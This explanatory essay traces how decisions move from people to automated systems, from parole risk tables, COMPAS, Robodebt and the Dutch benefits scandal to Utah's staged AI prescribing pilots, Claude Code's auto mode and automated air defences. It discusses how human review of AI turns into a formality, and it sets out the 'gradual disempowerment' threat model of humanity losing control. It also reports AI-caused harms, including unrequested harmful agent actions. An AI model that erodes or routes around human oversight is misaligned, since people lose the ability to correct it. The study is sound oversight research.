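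Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' homeland security committee, said officials had told the committee that a match was a "definitive" determination of a person's status, and that an agent could ignore a birth certificate showing American citizenship if the app indicated otherwise. Under that rule, an agent still makes the arrest, but the app determines the status on which the arrest depends. By contrast, the police at London Bridge let Shaun Thompson go after he showed them a picture of his passport.

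## How did risk scores move from advising officials to settling cases?

Risk scores estimate what people will do, such as commit another crime. Nobody can check such an estimate the way police could check Shaun Thompson's face match against his passport. If a parole board keeps a high scorer in prison, it never learns whether he would have reoffended.

### Burgess's points

In the mid-1920s, Illinois held more than 7,000 prisoners, and a supervisor and three assistants decided whom to parole. *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category* (Harcourt, 2003) reports that they could not review every case and spent two or three minutes with each prisoner they saw.

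Ernest Burgess, a Chicago sociologist who helped to study this system, proposed a table instead. He took the records of 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons and sorted them by 21 factors, including their offence, age, work record, father's nationality and "social type" (such as hobo or farm boy). He then worked out what share of the men in each category had broken parole.

*Prediction Methods and Parole* (Vold, 1931) illustrates Burgess's scoring with the prison at Joliet, where 28.4% of parolees broke parole. Burgess gave a man one point for each factor on which men in his category broke parole less often than that average. Men with a regular work record (12.2%) or an irregular one (24.3%) got the point, while men with only casual work (30.3%) or none (44.4%) did not. Burgess then added up each man's points and recorded how men with similar totals had done on parole.

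| Points | Men | Men who broke parole (rounded) | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 3 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 8 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 16 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 25 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 30 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 126 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 57 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 19 | 76.0% |

A new prisoner with 15 points therefore had an expected violation rate of 2.2%. The table separated the best risks from the worst very well, but few men had the lowest scores. A board that assumed everyone would keep to the rules would have been wrong about 285 of these 1,000 men. If it had predicted failure for the 110 men with six points or fewer, it would still have been wrong about 243, only 15% fewer. Even that comparison used the same men whose records Burgess had used to build the table. Schuessler (1955), in *Parole Prediction*, reports a similar average gain of 16% across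 22 published tables. The tables also went out of date. Illinois parolees in 1939 and 1940 broke parole less often than the state's 1938 table predicted.

Burgess defended his method by citing insurance, where such forecasts had already proved useful. The calculations are similar, but overestimating risk leads an insurer to charge a careful driver too much, while it may lead a parole board to keep a man in prison. Illinois adopted the method in 1932–33 and hired sociologists to prepare forecasts for the board, which still decided each case. The example of insurance did little to spread the idea. By 1961, Harcourt notes, only one other state used statistical prediction in parole decisions.

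### A grid that set the date

The federal government went further in the 1970s. Critics complained that parole officials treated similar prisoners differently. In *Federal Parole Guidelines*, a report by the US Board of Parole's own research unit, Hoffman (1975) warned that unguided discretion could lead to arbitrary decisions. The board's remedy was the Salient Factor Score, which it first tried in 1972. The score had seven items, mostly about the prisoner's criminal record. In *Parole Decision-Making*, Hoffman and Beck (1974) called it an "experience table", as Burgess had called his. Its designers copied his method of counting points because staff could use it easily. They also tested the score on two new groups of prisoners, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *A Comparison of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines Criminal History Category*.

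Officials looked up the score and the seriousness of the offence in a grid, which gave a range of months to serve. They could depart from the range when a case warranted it, but otherwise it applied. This is close to the third degree of delegation, in which a machine decides unless a person objects, although the grid was on paper. In 1981 the *Criminal Law Newsletter* described the grid as a system that "fixes release dates". The board had handed over this authority openly because it wanted its officials to have less discretion.

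Congress later abolished parole for federal crimes committed from November 1987 onward. The sentencing guidelines that replaced it also used a grid, with the seriousness of the offence on one axis and criminal history on the other.

### Malenchik and Loomis

Commercial tools used more information about a person's life. The Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), which two Canadian psychologists developed, covers work, family, money, friends, drinking and attitudes as well as criminal history. COMPAS, from the American company Northpointe, rates people's risk from one to ten. Anybody could recalculate a Burgess score by hand, but Northpointe kept its formula secret.

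Probation officers used these tools to plan supervision and treatment. They also wrote the reports judges read before sentencing, and they included the scores in those reports. In Indiana, Anthony Malenchik pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. He scored 41 on the LSI-R, in the high-risk category, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years, with two suspended.

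In *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), the Indiana Supreme Court upheld Malenchik's sentence. It ruled that a risk score is not a reason for a harsher sentence and should not determine a sentence's length, but may help a judge decide how someone serves it, for example on probation or in treatment. The tool's own manual said it was "never designed to assist in establishing the just penalty". In a companion case, which the Indiana Office of Court Services (2010) summarised, the court also allowed a judge to disregard a score.

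The Indiana judges cited a 1970s scoring system designed by Wisconsin's corrections department as evidence that such tools had a respectable history. Six years later, the Wisconsin Supreme Court in turn cited *Malenchik* in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing the police and using a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and the risk assessment. Loomis objected that he could not challenge a secret formula and that the judge had relied on data about other people. His expert witness compared COMPAS to car insurance to argue that it measures the risk of groups.

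The Wisconsin judges rejected Loomis's appeal but limited the use of COMPAS. A court may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat it as the deciding factor in whether a person can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every report with a COMPAS score must carry a written warning that the formula is secret, that scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals, that some studies have raised questions about bias against minorities, that nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that its makers did not develop it for sentencing.

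*Malenchik* supplied wording for both the permission and the limits, but it probably didn't determine the outcome of the case. Wisconsin's corrections department had already chosen COMPAS as the statewide tool in 2012, and a state appeals court had approved its use at sentencing in 2015.

The limits are weaker than they look. Loomis's judge mentioned the score when ruling out probation, which comes close to using it to choose prison. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this because the judge later said the sentence would have been the same without the score. Any judge can say that, and a long criminal record, the most obvious independent reason for the sentence, is also a large part of the score. Freeman (2016) argued in *Algorithmic Injustice* that the court had failed to protect defendants' right to due process.

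### What judges do with the scores

Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases. Judges elsewhere seem to follow such tools less closely. Kentucky made risk scores compulsory in bail decisions in 2011, and the legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that judges released only slightly more people and gradually returned to their earlier practices over the next few years. Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac found that judges in Virginia responded to risk scores in sentencing but often departed from them. For example, they were more lenient with young defendants, whom the scores rate as risky because young people reoffend more.

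In Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran an experiment that showed a judge pretrial risk scores in randomly selected cases. On average, the scores made little difference to the judge's decisions. None of these researchers tested whether judges obey the *Loomis* limits, but their results give little support to the fear that judges simply follow the score. Overriding scores can also cause harm. The economist Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores.

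### The case for statistical prediction

The best argument for giving scores more weight is that people predict badly without them. In 1934 an Illinois prison sociologist, Ferris Laune, asked prisoners to judge how fellow inmates would do on parole. Researchers later checked 110 of these cases. According to Schuessler, the prisoners' guesses were slightly less accurate than Burgess's points, though neither did much better than predictions based on the overall violation rate alone.

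The psychologist Paul Meehl made the general case for statistical prediction in 1954. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies, mostly from medicine and psychology, that compared statistical methods with expert judgment. The statistical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts were clearly more accurate in only 6% to 16%.

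Jon Kleinberg and colleagues applied the idea to bail in New York City in 2018. They estimated that an algorithm could have reduced crime among released defendants by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Anyone who wants to keep scores out of court therefore has to consider the people judges jail needlessly.

This evidence doesn't settle how courts should use scores. Researchers can see what released people did, but they have to estimate what jailed people would have done. Arrests are also an imperfect measure of crime, because police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others. The general success of statistical methods doesn't show that a particular product works well. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in 2018 that COMPAS was right about 65% of defendants in a Florida county, while the pooled guesses of people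 recruited online were right about 67%. A formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS.

The Wisconsin judges cited an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that COMPAS was far more likely to overrate the risk of Black defendants than of white defendants in the same county. Northpointe disputed this. Even with a perfect forecast, a judge would still have to decide how much punishment somebody deserves.

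### Robodebt

Robodebt, Australia's best-known failure of automated government, did not use prediction. Officials had compared benefit records with tax records since the early 1990s. If the two disagreed, an officer looked into the case and could ask an employer for payslips. Robodebt, which the government approved in 2015, removed most of the officers' work. A computer compared the records and sent a letter. If the person did not supply details of past earnings, the computer generally calculated a debt from their average income.

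Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax data mostly gave totals for much longer periods. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights. She correctly reports no earnings while on the benefit. The computer spreads her A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, she seems entitled to only A$50 a fortnight. The computer bills her for the other A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, a total of A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

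An officer could have used that figure as a reason to ask for her payslips. Robodebt instead treated it as her debt unless she disproved it, sometimes with documents from years earlier.

The government removed the officers to save money. This also allowed the number of cases to rise from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week in late 2016. Lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not fit the law.

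Ministers defended Robodebt by saying that earlier governments had also matched tax data and averaged incomes. This was partly true. Officers had sometimes used averages, but they had been able to look for better evidence first, so there was a precedent for averaging incomes but not for doing it without an officer's check.

In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled several times that an average alone could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. Because the tribunal did not publish rulings at that level, other claimants could not easily cite them. The scheme collapsed only in November 2019, when the government conceded a case that Deanna Amato of Melbourne had brought in the Federal Court.

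In 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. In 2023, a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In 2025, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

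### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax office wrongly treated thousands of parents who claimed childcare benefits as fraudsters. The algorithm often blamed for this decided much less than Robodebt's computer did. From 2013 the tax office used a model that learned from past claims to give new ones a risk score, and officials checked the claims with the highest scores. One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and in 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found its use unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the officials received no explanation of why a claim had scored highly.

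The model did not decide whether a parent had committed fraud or how much the parent owed. Many families came to the tax office's attention in other ways. The national ombudsman described one case in which officials investigating a childminding agency stopped the benefits of 232 families who used it, without good evidence against each family.

People were ruined by a rule that officials and judges read into the benefits law. Suppose childcare cost €10,000, of which the parent had to pay €1,000. If she could prove she had paid only €900, the tax office could demand the whole €9,000 benefit back. Officials who saw this was absurd believed the law gave them no choice, and the country's highest administrative court agreed that it didn't until October 2019. European restrictions on purely automated decisions would have helped little, because a person handled the claims the model selected.

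Politicians demanded a tougher approach after journalists revealed in 2013 that Bulgarian gangs had used false addresses to claim Dutch benefits, so the crackdown did not depend on an accepted older tool either.

A lawyer for some of the families, persistent journalists and two members of parliament exposed what had happened. A parliamentary committee concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) that the government, parliament and the courts had failed the parents, and the cabinet resigned the following month. By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

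## Is authority passing to today's AI systems by similar steps?

Robodebt removed most of its human checkers at once. Developers of newer AI systems more often plan to withdraw people in stages, and a few have published the stages or measured how far their users have reduced human checking. Their records show how people justified each step and whether they cited an earlier one.

### Utah's prescriptions

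On 6 January 2026, Utah announced that the company Doctronic could use AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. The state runs a regulatory sandbox, which exempts companies from some rules while they test AI products. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the pilot covers 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control.

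State officials defended the pilot by presenting the AI's decision as a small one. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* calls routine renewals "administrative work". A doctor had already chosen the drug, so the AI only had to judge whether the patient should keep taking it. *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, a newsletter from the law firm Quarles, noted that the permission did not cover initial prescriptions.

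Nine months later, Utah allowed AI to issue initial prescriptions too. In a pilot that began on 5 October, an AI from Nolla Health examines photographs of a patient's face and prescribes treatment for mild to moderate acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of oversight. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription, so the AI only recommends. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards, and each prescription stands unless the physician objects. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample, and the AI decides most cases alone.

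Officials don't seem to have relied on the renewals pilot to justify the acne pilot. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, cited a shortage of health workers, long waits and high prices. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, said acne was a good place to start because treatments applied to the skin work well, and mentioned more than 10,000 cases that the company had tested beforehand. The contract with Nolla, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), bases the permission on the law that created the sandbox and states that it is not an endorsement. The argument for renewals would have helped little anyway, because no doctor had already chosen the acne drug.

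The earlier pilot mattered more as a practical precedent, because the same office could reuse its procedure for loosening oversight in stages. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes the stages for Doctronic, and the Utah Department of Commerce set similar ones for Legion Health, which also renews prescriptions.

| Pilot | Doctor checks before the prescription goes out | Doctor checks afterwards | Later checks |
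|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, renewals | First 250 in each drug class | No separate stage | About 10%, chosen at random |
| Legion, renewals | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 | Monthly random sample |
| Nolla, first acne prescriptions | First 100 patients | Up to the 500th patient | Weekly sample |

Nolla's AI has the harder job but needs fewer advance checks. A system that is wrong 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 cases without a mistake, the same chance that a system with a 1.2% error rate has of getting through 250. Fewer checks may be reasonable for Nolla, because it can point to its earlier tests and a mistake over an acne cream usually does less harm than one over a blood pressure drug. But low stakes wouldn't justify fewer checks for a riskier drug. Fadul already hopes to treat patients from the age of 13, and sees promise in urinary infections, influenza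 and radiology.

### What does agreement with a doctor prove?

Legion's system had to agree with physicians on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's claim that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. These rates are less impressive for renewals than they sound. If doctors approve 99 requests in 100, a program that approved everything would also agree with them 99% of the time, and would miss the one patient who should stop taking the drug. Reviewers may also agree too readily when they have seen the machine's answer first, much as the FBI's examiners agreed with each other about Brandon Mayfield's print.

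Utah's standard procedure deals with part of this problem. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Department of Commerce expects companies to publish the results that triggered each change of stage, describe the kinds of cases in which reviewers disagreed with the AI, and compare that rate of disagreement with the rate among human reviewers. Courts accepted fingerprint examiners for a century without asking for anything similar. Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state has also brought in outside evaluators. They are needed because the companies otherwise supply most of the evidence about their own products.

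Doctors tried to stop the first pilot. In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only afterwards. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the board strongly recommended suspending the pilot. The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), which noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. The pilot continued. Boyd later said that board members had helped develop the acne pilot, so the doctors had gained a say in the next step but had not prevented it.

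A general law may now follow the pilots, much as Britain planned a face recognition statute after police had begun using camera vans. Utah published a draft on 24 November. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft separates systems that wait for a clinician's decision, systems that act first under an approved protocol, and systems that diagnose or prescribe without meaningful review. Meaningful review requires a licensed provider to evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. Checking a weekly sample wouldn't meet this definition, so the draft would at least stop a company from implying that a doctor still decides in the last stage of such a pilot.

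### When the law asks for a precedent

American medical device law includes a precedent chain. A manufacturer can usually get a new device onto the market by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, which regulators call the predicate. Most medical AI products have reached the market this way.

The US Food and Drug Administration could not clear IDx-DR by comparing it with an earlier device, because there was no suitable predicate. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina and reports whether a diabetic patient has eye disease that needs a specialist, without a doctor interpreting them. Its inventor, Michael Abràmoff, and colleagues tested it on 900 patients enrolled at ten primary care clinics. They decided in advance that it had to detect the disease in at least 85% of patients who had it and rule it out in at least 82.5% of those who did not. It achieved 87.2%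 and 90.7%, and the agency authorized it in April 2018.

This is one of the clearest cases in which measured performance, rather than an earlier use, justified a transfer of authority. The trial tested the system with the same degree of delegation it would have in clinics, and on the kind of patients clinics would see. But the authorization created a category of device that later manufacturers could cite as a predicate. A chain of precedents can therefore start with good evidence and continue by comparison with earlier devices, though the later devices still need evidence of their own.

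### How much do software users let agents do?

Software developers have handed over authority faster than doctors have, mostly without anyone's permission. Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. When Anthropic studied it in early 2026, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could turn off these requests.

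Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used automated analysis of millions of interactions to see what people did with this choice. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is a stretch of work between the moment Claude starts and the moment it stops.)

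Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the number of interruptions overstates how much checking they do. In Anthropic's breakdown of the reasons, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

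The study can't show that experience itself changed people, because users who reach 750 sessions may have been keener on automation from the beginning. The results also cover only one company's product. The longest turns, the top one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, while the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The growth was smooth and didn't jump whenever Anthropic released a new model, which suggests that habits matter as well as better technology.

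None of these users had to defend the change to anyone. It became normal without a debate, and nobody needed to cite a precedent.

### Replacing the person who clicks "approve"

In August 2026 Anthropic made a larger change. By default, users would no longer have to approve each action in new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. A separate automatic check would allow safe actions and block those that looked destructive or irreversible. In late October the company began extending this "auto mode" to most of its Claude apps.

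Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change with measurements. Users were approving 97% of requests, which suggested that many clicked without reading. The company then paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced an ordinary request on the screen with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command, while the automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

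Testers' refusals fell quickly, from about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Nearly the same test would show whether a police officer's review of face matches had become a formality.

Anthropic has good evidence that its check works better than the approval people were actually giving. The comparison may be a little unfair to those people, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose. But auto mode also had better results in real use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. People choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

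People may have failed because they are poor reviewers or because the software asked them too often. When Claude presented whole plans for approval, users rejected 39% of them. A design with fewer, more important requests might have kept people's attention, but the experiment didn't test one. Anthropic's first design asked for so many approvals that people stopped reading the requests, and their inattention then became the argument for automating the reviews. The first design therefore shaped the later decision by tiring the human reviewers.

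Anthropic has limited the automatic check's authority. The check is designed never to approve sending private code or passwords outside, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. After the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

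### "Incrementally release the human"

Engineers in other industries expect to follow a similar path. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026. One, a consultant on underwater robots for the energy industry, said people must always be in the loop at the start, but he expected to "incrementally release the human" once the system had earned confidence. Several others described the same sequence, in which people move from approving each decision to watching over the system.

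The consultant also described engineers who gave a robot more autonomy without first repeating their controlled tests. In a trial, the $5 million vehicle went off course after its third obstacle, and a fail-safe shut it down. He blamed the missing tests, not autonomy itself. In his view, each increase in autonomy needs new evidence, not just confidence from the previous step.

Others worked under firm limits. A retail bank required a person in the loop for every AI system, regardless of its record, and a defence engineer cited a national law on responsibility for lethal decisions. Bosch and colleagues chose their interviewees for variety, so the study shows that both approaches exist but not which is more common.

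Authorities have also taken back power they had granted. In August 2023, California let Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, charge for driverless taxi rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October, one of its cars hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about twenty feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later, the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year. Cruise's rival Waymo kept its permits, which suggests that regulators were judging Cruise's conduct rather than driverless cars in general.

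### How similar is this to fingerprints and faces?

As police identification moved from fingerprints to face search, the machines changed and the databases covered more people, but an officer or examiner still formally made the decision. In Utah's pilots and in Claude Code, the task stays much the same while the person gradually stops taking part in the decision. Defenders of the later stages therefore can't offer Basu's reassurance that a human makes the final decision, and have to argue that the machine decides well enough without one.

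That may be why they cite precedents less and measurements more. One of Bosch's interviewees, who led software development at a company that plans airline crews' schedules, did use an argument like Basu's. He said that "optimization, automation, et cetera from before" also had to be trustworthy. Airlines had relied for decades on scheduling software whose reasoning their staff couldn't follow. This comparison is stronger than most, because the old software made the same kind of decision for the same people. But a language model might make different mistakes, and the interviewee's own answer was to keep measuring the results.

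Practical precedent is at least as strong for today's AI systems as it was for the police. Utah reused its staged procedure, and a default setting shifts every user who never thought about the question. The pace is also fast. Utah went from prescription renewals to first prescriptions before it had a full year of reports on the first pilot.

The evidence is better than the police had at a comparable stage, but it could still fall short. Brian Anderson, who leads the Coalition for Health AI, thinks the industry's biggest obstacle is proving that its tools work, not policy (Hughes, 2026, *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*). If he is right, staged pilots are a sensible way to test them, provided that a bad result stops the next stage.

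### A model of skill and reliance

Staged release assumes that people can take the work back if the machine performs poorly. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) offers a mathematical reason to doubt this. In its model, one person does many similar tasks and can hand some of them to an AI. The model has two variables, both between 0 and 1. Skill, *s*, measures how well the person works alone, and reliance, *r*, is the share of tasks the person hands over. The AI's skill, *a*, is fixed.

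With the paper's standard settings, the variables change at these rates:

- Skill: *s*(1 − *s*) × [(1 − *r*)(1 − *s*) − 2*rs*]
- Reliance: 3*r*(1 − *r*) × [(1 − *s*)² − (1 − *a*)²]

In the first formula, people gain skill from the tasks they do themselves and lose it by handing tasks over. In the second, (1 − *s*)² is the person's average error and (1 − *a*)² is the AI's. People rely on the AI more when its error is smaller than theirs, and less when it is larger.

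In this model, the only stable outcomes are that the person becomes fully skilled and stops using the AI, or hands over everything and loses the skill. Which one they reach depends on which side of a boundary they start. The Pólya urn, by contrast, could settle at any mixture of colours.

Suppose the AI's skill is 0.5, the person's is 0.4, and the person hands over 30% of tasks. The person's error working alone is 0.6², or 0.36, and the AI's is 0.5², or 0.25. The average error with AI help is therefore 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.327, an immediate improvement of about 9%.

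But the person now learns at only 30% of the speed of someone working alone. Solving the equations step by step shows skill rising to about 0.43 and then falling because reliance keeps increasing. Skill never reaches the AI's 0.5, so the person never has a reason to hand over less. Eventually the AI does everything, with an error of 0.25, whereas the same person without the AI would eventually have reached an error of zero.

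If the person starts by handing over 20% of tasks instead of 30%, their skill passes 0.5 in time. The person then does better than the AI, takes work back and ends up fully skilled. The small difference at the start decides the outcome, even though both people always respond sensibly to how well the AI is doing.

The bad result depends on strong assumptions that anyone who practises alone eventually becomes perfect, though few people do, that skill fades to nothing without practice, and that delegated tasks teach nothing. Huang and Vishnoi relax several of these, for example by letting people learn from the AI's work, and still find a low-skill outcome, though people then keep some of their skill. They present the model as a description of a pattern and haven't fitted it to real workers. It agrees with experiments they cite on writing, programming and mathematics, in which people did better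 with AI but learned or remembered less.

A better AI draws more people into full reliance, but it also makes full reliance less harmful. With an AI skill of 0.95, the final error would be only 0.0025. If only the quality of the work counts, a very good AI makes the loss of human skill almost harmless. The loss matters if somebody still has to check the AI, as a doctor reviewing a weekly sample is meant to do. One of Bosch's interviewees, an engineering lead at a bank, had already noticed that colleagues who left their thinking to AI became unable to judge its answers.

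### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that humanity could lose control of its future through many ordinary decisions to use AI, without any system rebelling or seizing power.

The argument is that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and cultures need people to create and pass on ideas. If AI can do these jobs more cheaply, institutions have less reason to look after the people who used to do them. Competition discourages holding back, since a company or country that keeps people in charge may fall behind one that doesn't. Losses of human influence also reinforce each other. For instance, companies that no longer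 depend on workers can use their wealth to influence laws, and governments that no longer depend on taxes from wages have less reason to resist. Eventually people might be unable to reverse the process, even if most of them wanted to.

One objection is that people could live well without being needed, because they would still own the machines and have votes. Countries that live on oil revenue are a rough comparison. Many of their governments don't need their citizens' taxes and are poorly accountable to them, which supports Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Norway is an exception, perhaps because it was a stable democracy before it found oil. This suggests that institutions can survive the change if they are already strong. But ownership of AI is concentrated, and Norway still needed its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers after it found oil.

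Others may hope that AI advisers will help by warning ordinary people when they are losing influence. These advisers would have to act in their users' interests and be about as capable as the systems that companies and governments use. Even then, the warnings wouldn't remove the competitive pressure that causes people to lose influence.

A more practical reply is that developers can still choose how independently an agent works, as Feng and colleagues point out. Anthropic, for example, does not let its automatic check approve certain actions. But the company reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Early adopters may simply be more productive, but if auto mode causes even part of that gain, a firm that insists on approving every action will complete fewer changes than it could.

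There is also little direct evidence of how far the process has gone. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, distinguish asking an AI for information from adopting its answer in an important decision with little checking. They find that most studies measure what people say they do or would do, and that too few observe real decisions to show how often people adopt an AI's answer in this way. Older research on automation found that people sometimes trust machines too much, but also stop using them after seeing them make mistakes.

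Kulveit and colleagues' argument would be seriously weakened if institutions repeatedly took authority back from AI that performed badly, even after coming to depend on it. California's suspension of Cruise is only weak evidence against the argument, because San Francisco still had plenty of human drivers and did not depend on Cruise.

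## Did automated air defences set the terms of the debate on autonomous weapons?

Navies gave machines part of the decision to fire long before any city licensed a driverless taxi, and they would find it harder to take that decision back. Since 1980, American warships have carried Phalanx, a gun that can shoot at an incoming missile without a sailor's order. Diplomats first met to discuss autonomous weapons in 2014. These are usually defined as weapons that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further human action. Phalanx already fitted that definition, so the diplomats had to decide what to do about weapons that armed forces had used for more than thirty years.

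### How the weapons work

The Phalanx gun is a ship's last defence against missiles. One radar sweeps the surroundings, and software discards objects that are moving too slowly or will miss the ship, then picks the most urgent of the rest. A second radar tracks both that target and the bullets, so the software can correct the aim while the gun fires up to 75 rounds a second.

Sailors set Phalanx's firing criteria beforehand and choose its mode. In manual mode, it tracks the target and recommends firing, but a sailor has to press the button. In automatic mode, it fires at whatever meets the criteria unless somebody stops it. The gun is effective to about 1.5 kilometres, and a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers that distance in five seconds. A sailor who takes two seconds to read the screen and react uses 40% of that time.

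The Phalanx gun cannot tell friend from enemy on its own. During the Gulf War in February 1991, the battleship USS Missouri released clouds of metal strips to confuse an Iraqi missile's radar. A Phalanx on a nearby American frigate, in automatic mode, fired at the strips, and four rounds hit the Missouri.

Patriot, a land-based American system, fires missiles at targets many kilometres away. Its software uses each object's speed, height and flight path to classify it, for instance as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. Patriot also sends a coded radio query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. It then ranks threats by how soon they could hit something the battery is protecting, and assigns launchers to them. In semi-automatic mode, soldiers in a control van approve each launch. In automatic mode, Patriot launches unless the soldiers intervene, which is the third of the four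 degrees of delegation.

### Twenty-eight systems

Bode and Watts (2021) report in *Meaning-less Human Control* that at least 89 armed forces use air defence systems. They catalogued the automated features of 28 of these systems, then examined how people and machines had worked together in four systems that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft.

Bode and Watts concluded that decades of using automated air defences had eroded "meaningful human control", which requires that people have enough information, time and power to direct each use of force. The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in 2013. Bode and Watts argue that control has become meaningless in two senses. In some situations, operators can't really deliberate because the system is too fast and complex. And as armed forces handed over more tasks, operators went from actively controlling the systems to passively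 supervising them, so "human control" came to describe a smaller role than it once had.

For control to be meaningful, they say, operators need more than a button that stops the launch. They must also understand how the system picks targets and where it tends to go wrong, know enough about the situation around them, and be able to question its choice of targets.

### Who decided to fire?

Automation contributed much more to some of the failures that Bode and Watts examined than to others. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system, which combines its radar and weapons, had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing and sending a civilian code, but crew members told the captain it was a fighter descending towards them. Navy investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed,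 and blamed stress and the crew's expectation of an attack.

The software may still have added to the confusion. It had given the airliner a new track number after combining its data with another ship's, and the old number had passed to a distant American aircraft that was descending. A sailor who looked up the old number would have seen the wrong plane. But the captain decided to fire, so automation contributed at most misleading information.

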